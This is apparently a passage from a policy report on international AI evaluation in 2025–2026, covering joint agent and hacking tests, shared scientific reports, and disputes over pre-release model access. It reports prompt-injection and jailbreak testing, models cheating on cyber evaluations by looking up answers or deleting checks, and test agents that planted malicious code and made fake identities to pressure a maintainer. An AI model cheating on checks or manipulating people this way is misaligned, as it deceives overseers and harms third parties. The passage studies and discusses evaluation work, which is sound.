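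Canada's Farsi team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. The team thought this was because the agents were worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, often failing partway through, and not because they were more careful. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, which is a good reason to repeat these tests with each generation of models rather than rely on old results.

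Two language models graded the agents this time. On average they disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classed the request as innocent.

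### Hacking tasks

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other open-weight models on hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. Each agent had ten attempts at every puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results.

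Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit to 5 million helped one model solve almost no additional Cybench puzzles, even though it had used all its tokens about 81% of the time when it failed a puzzle. The other model tended to give up early. Both models were fairly weak at hacking, and UK AISI warned that a low token limit could make a more capable model look less dangerous than it is.

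A model's score also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. Averaging over all attempts gives partial credit for such a puzzle. Testers can instead use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, pass@k is about 97%, so the same model could score 30% or 97% on that puzzle. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one for a company that needs an agent to work the first time.

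The institutes also tested temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but their published findings contradict each other. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt the performance of "Model E" but not "Model F". The list of key findings has the two models reversed, as does UK AISI's online summary. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right because it includes the measurements. The error is small, but it could mislead other testers, and the exercise was meant to teach them which settings matter.

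Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller joint study, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). It addressed one of the main weaknesses of the larger exercise, its artificial tasks, by using 12 routine jobs, such as employee onboarding. The two institutes looked at five types of leakage risk. According to a later paper by Singapore AISI (2026), these included failing to recognise a password as sensitive and sending internal information to outsiders.

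### From lessons to common guidance

The members agreed on some basic principles when they met in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute published a summary in early 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should choose settings that suit the test's purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also test across languages and cultures, check transcripts for errors, report each test separately with a measure of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

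Many of these principles follow from the joint exercises. The three different SQuAD2.0 scores, for example, show why a tester has to choose between measuring best performance and measuring ordinary use. But the exercises fell short of some of the principles. Because the institutes hid the models' identities in the agent exercise, an outsider can't repeat it exactly. The multilingual results and the main results on fraud and leaks came from single runs, so it is hard to tell a real difference from chance.

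The members left several harder questions open, including those that Singapore, Canada and France later took up in their guides. They did not agree on how much a report template should vary, and they had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how the tested ability could cause harm. The last question is important for frontier safety because a score on a hacking puzzle means little until somebody explains what an attacker could do with the same skill.

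The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for its Seoul meeting in July 2026. It is a practical guide for outside testers who use existing tests and automated grading. Its main recommendations include dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. If testers adjusted prompts using the final-score questions, they might choose a prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score would be too high.

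Other advice in the guide would have helped the pilot teams. Testers should start with small runs and compare their results with the developer's published scores, which might have alerted Singapore to its GSM8K problem sooner. They should record the settings, the exact model version, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next token, its output can vary for technical reasons. Testers should also check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. Given the Japanese results, that sample needs enough harmful replies to show how many the grader misses.

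The guide also warns about models that cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or deleting a check they would fail. It recommends reading transcripts to catch this, and using automated scans when there are too many to read.

The guide covers only a small part of what the Network has studied. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which rules out most of the multilingual exercise. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. It also leaves out studies of whether AI helps people do a task better than tools such as an internet search would. Those studies are among the more direct ways to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The guide is closest to the 2024 pilot, the simplest of the three exercises. After Seoul, the members planned to work on further guidance with particular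 attention to agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who contributed, and who was missing

Kenya made a substantive contribution to the exercises. Its institute wrote ten fraud tasks and matching tools for the agent exercise, and the other members translated them for their own tests. Some tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, and its operator Safaricom. Singapore replaced them with Airtel Money and Airtel in the Hindi version. A team in London or Tokyo could easily overlook mobile-money fraud, which is an obvious thing to test in Kenya. Kenyan annotators also caught errors in the automated grading. One reply began "Samahani, siwezi", which means "Sorry, I can't", but the grader recorded that the model had not refused.

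Singapore made the largest contribution overall. It helped run the pilot, led much of the later work, and provided software, annotation guides and speakers of Malay and Hindi. Because Singapore ran the models centrally, countries such as Kenya could take part in the language tests without powerful computers of their own. The Network could use the same low-cost approach to include more countries, such as Nigeria for tests in Hausa or Yoruba. Singapore also put the multilingual test questions in a public repository, so researchers outside the Network can use them.

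The Network has so far tested other languages mostly through speakers who live in member countries. Canada tested Farsi and Telugu, Singapore tested Hindi, and Australia tested Mandarin. This works less well when a prompt depends on local laws or customs. The Canadian annotator for Cantonese judged replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts stopped making sense. One depended on the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems, which had already expired in Canada. A tester in Hong Kong would have applied Hong Kong law. If India's institute had been invited, it could have judged Telugu and Hindi replies by Indian laws and customs.

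The United States, home to more leading AI companies than any other country, was the only member missing from the later exercises. It had co-led the pilot, but does not appear among the participants in the multilingual or agent exercise, the two largest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also leaves it out. The change of administration in January 2025 may have contributed to its absence, though none of the participants has given that reason in their reports. The United States did contribute indirectly, since the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and the Network's guide draws heavily on an American one, NIST AI 800-2.

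None of the exercises involved a model that the institutes identified as unreleased. Nearly all the models they tested had open weights. The larger model in the fraud and leakage tests did not, but Seah and colleagues mention no special access, so its developer may already have been selling access to it. Open models make joint testing easier because every team can run its own copy without a company's agreement. But anyone can already use these models, so a worrying result comes too late to affect their release. Over the same period, UK AISI was separately testing unreleased models from leading companies.

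## Scientific reports written by many countries

The writers of a shared scientific report read what researchers, companies and governments have already published, compare the findings and judge how far to trust them. This takes far fewer resources than testing models together, which requires software, translators and a model to test. The writers also need no access to unreleased models, so nobody has to hand over anything secret when another country joins. Shared reports are therefore the easiest way to include more countries.

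A government can take part by naming one scientist. Australia did little more than that for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the main review of this kind. According to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, represented Australia, and four Australian organisations also contributed.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

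The UK government commissioned the report at Bletchley under the working title "State of the Science". A team chaired by Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Models changed so much between the two full editions that the team also published two shorter updates.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides Bengio. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts. A full draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition.

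None of these reviewers can block a sentence, so a government can argue against a finding but cannot make the writers remove it. The advisory panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers act on comments where they think it appropriate. Bengio has final responsibility.

The writers are a much less international group than the advisers. Only one of the 33, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an employer outside Europe and North America, while nine work at American universities. Two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the 18 industry reviewers include no Chinese AI company. UK AISI supplies most of the secretariat, and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, supplies the rest. Nigeria and Indonesia can comment on the report through their representatives, but the writers, nearly all of them at Western institutions, decide what it says.

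### The comparison with the climate panel

The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* describes the 2025 edition as inspired by the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The report and the IPCC both review existing research and leave policy to governments. They differ most in how much power governments have over the text.

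The IPCC has 195 member governments. They nominate scientists as authors, comment on drafts, and meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments decide by consensus, so one government can hold up approval of a sentence. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. At a session in Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the analysis.

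The advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence about rising temperatures as somebody else's opinion after approving it. No government has approved the International AI Safety Report in this way, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. News stories that call the findings "backed by" some number of countries therefore overstate what those countries agreed to.

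But government approval is slow, and an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Bengio and his colleagues had to update their report twice in one year. An AI report on the IPCC's schedule would describe models that nobody used any more, so they were probably right to give up government approval for speed.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, 30 countries and three international organisations nominated the 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 edition. One of those countries did not take part in the next edition.

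| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations represented | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| China | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No |
| Scope | Wide, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the 2026 edition, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The administration gave no public reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been pulling out of international projects, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization at about the same time.

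The writers published without American support. The IPCC's consensus rule would have let the United States hold up the summary. Every other country at Bletchley kept a representative on the panel, including the 14 outside the Network, and Mexico and New Zealand had one too. The report is therefore more inclusive than the Network by number of countries. The American absence still matters because the United States has legal power over most of the companies the report is about.

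Bengio and his colleagues chose the narrower scope to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel, which covers AI much more broadly.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The UN General Assembly set out the mandates of the panel and the Global Dialogue in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publishes a report every year and shorter briefs when it sees a need. Like Bengio's team, it makes no policy recommendations. It may not deal with military uses of AI, and its members take this to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

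The UN Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States, which had not blocked the resolution six months earlier, objected to the panel and demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

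The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, so the American government's opposition did not keep American scientists out. Eight members come from African countries, whereas only three African countries have a representative on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Russia and Iran, which were not at Bletchley, have one member each. Most importantly, the UN panel's members write the text rather than just advise on it, which gives scientists from poorer countries more control over what it says.

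Nationality is an imperfect measure of inclusion, though. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, have made their careers at American universities. Their appointments bring in people who know those countries, but do less to build research there.

Governments don't approve the UN panel's text either. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They decide by what they call "broad consensus". Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that a finding needed this consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member has to endorse every point, so one person presumably can't veto a sentence, but a claim that splits the panel is likely to be left out.

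The panel released its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. Its members found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, including how much AI helps people outside government make biological weapons and whether the many existing rules and codes for AI work in practice.

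The panel wrote the report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The haste shows in places. For example, the report claims that AI tools have helped pupils when teachers were well prepared, but its only reference for this is a 2017 paper on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. This is a small mistake in a long document, but checking references is a large part of a scientific panel's job.

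The UN report also relies on the International AI Safety Report for some of its main points, including companies' control of safety information. Bengio leads both projects, and two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Agreement between the two reports therefore doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

The UN has posted the executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in the six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. The panel's next annual report will go to a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page.

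### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what scientists should study next, whereas the two reports above review what they already know. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, attended by about 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from American universities and Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua. The organisers included Bengio, the American physicist Max Tegmark, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, but the participants did not negotiate on behalf of their countries.

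In spite of the word "priorities" in the title, the document doesn't rank research problems from most to least urgent. It sorts them into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Better tests for dangerous abilities belong here.
- Development covers ways to build systems that are trustworthy from the start. Researchers have to work out how to specify what a system should do, how to train it to do that, and how to check that it does.
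- Control covers what happens once a system is in use. People need to be able to monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and limit the damage.

Because this list doesn't rank its items, it would be little help to a government that can fund only one project. Leaving it unranked probably made agreement easier, since nobody had to accept that their own subject came last.

The document's more useful idea is that competitors can gain from sharing some kinds of safety research. Rival aircraft makers, for instance, exchange information about accidents because a crash damages the whole industry. Similarly, a company or country could share a better method for detecting that a model is misleading its users, without giving away how to build a stronger model. Chinese and American scientists can work together on this kind of research even while their governments compete.

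### The dependence on what companies publish

Reviewers can only summarise evidence they can see, and companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI. The UN panel's members acknowledge that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly get the test data that developers choose to share.

Two of the main findings in the 2026 safety report rely on what companies disclosed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks. Both findings are alarming, so the companies clearly don't publish only good news. But if a company ran a worrying test and kept the result to itself, the report's writers would have no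 way of knowing, even if more countries joined the advisory panel.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the AI companies. The UN panel reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure that relies on work by METR, an American nonprofit that tests models. University researchers study models that are already public. Reviewers can also point out what evidence is missing, so governments know what to ask companies for.

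Supporters of shared reports argue that countries need a common set of facts before they can agree on rules. Climate policy gives this argument some support. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. But unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without oil companies' permission, AI researchers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

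A common set of facts isn't always necessary either. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, in December 2023, more than a year before the first full safety report. Shared facts matter more for agreements between rivals, where each side suspects the other of picking facts that suit it. Chinese officials have more reason to trust a report that Chinese scientists helped review than one from an American company.

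These reports are still worth writing, although the objection about company evidence is right about their limits. They cost little and give officials in countries with no testers of their own a reliable summary of what is publicly known. They can't show what is inside an unreleased model, and governments that want to know will need access or a legal right to the information.

### Use in law and policy

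One of the clearer links between an international report and legislation is in California. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and they used the 2025 safety report to describe the main risks in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. His office presented the law as a response to the experts' recommendations. The experts drew on many other sources, so it is hard to say how much the safety report influenced the law.

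The UN panel has a more direct route to governments. All member states received its report shortly before the first Global Dialogue. But this doesn't show that anyone acted on the report, and a few months is very little time for it to influence a law.

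## Who may test the most advanced models before release

Testing an unreleased model requires its developer's consent, and in 2026 it became clear that a foreign government may also need the US government's consent. Testers who have only the access customers get can miss most of the danger.

### Four forms of access

In the simplest form of access, testers use the product as customers will, with all its safeguards on, and try to make it misbehave. This needs little security beyond a protected account. If testers try 300 jailbreaks and none works, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. But that holds only for jailbreaks like the ones they tried, and an attacker may think of a better one.

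Testers limited to ordinary use also can't tell how much of a low success rate is due to the safeguards and how much to the model's lack of skill. An attacker succeeds with probability b × c, where b is the chance of getting past the safeguards and c is the chance that the model can then do the harmful task, and these testers can measure only the product. If 2 attempts in 100 produce working attack code, the safeguards may be stopping 98% of attempts on a model that can write the code every time (b = 0.02, c = 1), or the safeguards may be useless and the model bad at hacking (b = 1, c = 0.02). The first model is far more dangerous, because one good jailbreak, once it spreads online, could raise the success rate from 2% to nearly 100%.

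A company can help testers tell these cases apart by giving them the model with its safeguards removed. This sets b to 1, so the testers can measure c directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much can depend on safeguards. They share one underlying model, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos.

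A model without safeguards will help anyone who obtains the login, so the institute has to restrict and record its use. It also has to contain the model. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that summer in configurations that neither company sells. AI agents in the tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but a less careful institute could cause the kind of attack it is trying to prevent.

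Testers can learn even more if the company shows them the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A tester who sees only the final answer may credit a model with a skill when it has found a shortcut. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The reasoning can expose such cheating and can also show that a model has recognized a test, though models don't always write down what drives their behaviour. Training details also help, because a high score may reflect memory if the test puzzles were in the training data.

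Companies guard this material closely, since a rival could use the reasoning to train its own model. They are likely to insist on confidentiality agreements and to limit access to a short list of named staff. Under those terms, outsiders can't fully check the tester's conclusions.

Testers get the deepest access when they work inside the company. They can examine models that staff already use internally, months before launch, and repeat tests as training continues. In an early post, the AI Security Institute suggested testing at intervals over a system's whole life, for example when a model overtakes the previous best one during training. Testers inside the company can also see whether it follows its own safety procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. The company has to trust them with its most valuable secrets. Their independence is harder to protect because they depend on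 the company for a desk, a login and an honest account of what else there is to see.

### The agreements in London and Washington

UK AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said the institute had tested more than 30 models in its first two years, counting tests before and after release. In return, the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help the two companies fix them, as the AI Security Institute explains in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

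The American institute that is now CAISI signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as memoranda of understanding, with no legal force, that gave the institute access to models before and after release. According to NIST, the institute intended to work closely with UK AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

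Because these agreements are voluntary, a company can refuse to share a model. It can presumably also leave the model's safeguards on, withhold training details, or share the model only a few days before launch, when there is no time for long tests. None of this carries a legal penalty. The EU, by contrast, has a legal power to evaluate models.

Outsiders can't tell how often companies refuse. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests. This is reasonable, because a company may not want competitors to know that a new model is coming, but it means the public will probably hear of a refusal only if somebody leaks it.

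The American agreements are also voluntary, but the US government has other ways to influence companies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, his administration acted without a company's consent.

### The June suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to a group of senators in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

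A jailbreak prompted the order. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to access the hacking capabilities behind those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on sale for months and that the concern did not justify the order.

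*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, sets out the two legal grounds the department gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item.

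Both powers already existed, but the department used them in a new way by treating access to a model as an export. On this view, a British tester who types a question in London and gets an answer from a computer in America has received an export. The department could therefore require a licence for every foreign evaluation of an American model, even if the model never leaves the country. No court ruling was needed in practice, because Anthropic complied the same day.

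The department gave Anthropic these grounds, but the government gave the public no official explanation at the time, according to a news report that Representative Liccardo's office reposted. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to an AP story in Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Defenders use these models to find holes in their own systems, so a ban also deprives them of a tool for protecting those systems.

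On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organizations. A source quoted by ARY News said there were more than 100. The department also exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

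Britain fared fairly well in this episode. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late July, UK AISI was either still testing Mythos 5 or testing it again.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

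Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organizations only, and UK AISI did not get access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The Financial Times reported the story. According to a Russian-language summary of its report, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* ("Anthropic Denied Britain Access to a New AI Model"), some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. It had said at the launch that it was working with the American government to widen access quickly, in the United States and abroad.

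Parliament was already unhappy with UK AISI for another reason. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, about a meeting the committee had requested in July. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that the institute had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then offered a date when members were away.

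In a letter to Byrne later in the dispute, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete confirmed that UK AISI had not been given Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic had given it to "no organisations outside of the US". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint quoted another passage, in which he wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

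The Astra test is good evidence that Britain had not lost all access. De Zoete's point about Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organizations, yet UK AISI was allowed to test it. The letter as quoted doesn't explain what changed between the two models. A promise of "a range of models" also need not cover all of them.

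In early September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* made a case for treating Mythos 5.1 as a single decision rather than a policy, and proposed Anthropic's next frontier model as the test. On 22 September Anthropic launched that model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

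A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The official claimed that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British record unless American testers had finished with Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before UK AISI began. They may have, since the request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban.

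The American reason is a serious one. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, it makes sense to repair them before more people have the model, and each extra tester adds another place it could leak from. But British power stations and hospitals use much of the same software. A British team might also find flaws that the Americans had missed, particularly as UK AISI is better funded than CAISI. Even a short delay can deprive Britain of the whole benefit of early testing, because if the American review ends on launch day, UK AISI gets the model at the same time as everybody else.

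Britain responded mildly and did not publicly object to the request or demand the models. In a statement carried by Business Standard, the government stressed the two countries' close cooperation and argued that nobody could deal with such risks alone. It had little to bargain with, and a public quarrel would probably have made matters worse. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in August but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

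### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The next day, Narayan (2026) announced in a London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the British government had worked with Washington and the companies for weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

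"Retain" was a careful choice of word because, as The Indian Express noted, ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so they could hardly announce that they had regained it.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access to it was significant because Google had restricted it to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. But the request Politico reported went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model doesn't show that those two companies had resumed sharing theirs. Narayan did not say whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The reversal probably happened, given the Telegraph's report and the minister's confidence, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggest.

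When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that depends on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He was still "very confident" that the institute could test the current generation of models. Nobody has published a written guarantee, and the administration, which changed its policy within three weeks, could change it again.

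Britain's position in the dispute is unusual. It has a large institute and years of good relations with the companies, and its ministers could raise the matter in New York and at a royal residence. Few other members of the Network could do the same, and countries outside it have even less influence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While Britain was trying to keep its early access, the two American companies promised closer access to outside evaluators. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies host evaluators from independent organizations. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

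The pledges could fix a weakness in the British and American agreements, under which the tester usually waits for a company to hand over a nearly finished model. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine a model while there is still time to change it. But the pledges are public promises like the others, and much depends on their terms. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or whom the company can remove at will, lacks much of an inspector's independence.

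A non-American body probably could not count on one of these places, even if a company wanted to offer it. The June order applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. A British or Kenyan evaluator working in San Francisco would also have needed a licence, and would have lost access to both models that afternoon. As long as the US government claims this power, it can decide which foreigners work inside an American AI company. The White House made its September request within two weeks of the pledges, so there was little sign that it regarded foreign evaluators as a special case.

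### What one cyber evaluation would take

If a new institute in Brazil had no agreement with any company and wanted to test how well an unreleased American model can hack, it would need computing power, skilled staff, secure premises and permission.

Computing power is the easiest cost to estimate. The Network's joint hacking exercise used 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of at most about 3 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost no more than $30,000.

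Those puzzles are too easy for a serious test of a leading model, which should include longer tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Suppose the institute sets ten such tasks and allows ten attempts at each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. If the model used all of them, the test would take 10 billion tokens and cost $100,000 at the same price. A lower token limit would save money but, as the joint exercise showed, it could also hide what a capable model can do.

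Staff would cost more. Five testers working for three months at UK AISI's pay ceiling of £145,000 a year would earn about £181,000 in total, or roughly $240,000, though Brazilian salaries would probably be lower. Finding suitable testers would be harder than paying them. They need to be good enough at hacking to judge what the model does, and the government has to vet them because their results may describe unfixed flaws in real software.

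The premises need not be large. The model would normally stay on the company's computers, so the institute would have to protect its logins, test questions and results. It would also need a closed network for the simulated targets, strict limits on what an agent can reach, and someone watching who can stop the test. Agents created fake identities in UK AISI's tests, which is a good reason to spend money on these precautions.

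The evaluation costs about $340,000, not counting premises. That is around 3% of what CAISI was due to receive in 2026, and many middle-income countries could afford it.

None of them can buy permission, however. The company has to agree first, and it gains little from a tester it doesn't know. If Washington applied the June rules again, the institute would also need an export licence or a place on a list of trusted partners. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). British staff could train the Brazilian testers and share test methods with them, but they can't pass on a model that a company has given them in confidence.

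Without permission to test a model before release, the institute could wait and test the public version with its safeguards on, but it would then mostly learn how well the model refuses requests. A model with open weights is a better alternative, because the institute could run it on its own or rented computers and remove the safeguards without anyone's consent. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open and closed models and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

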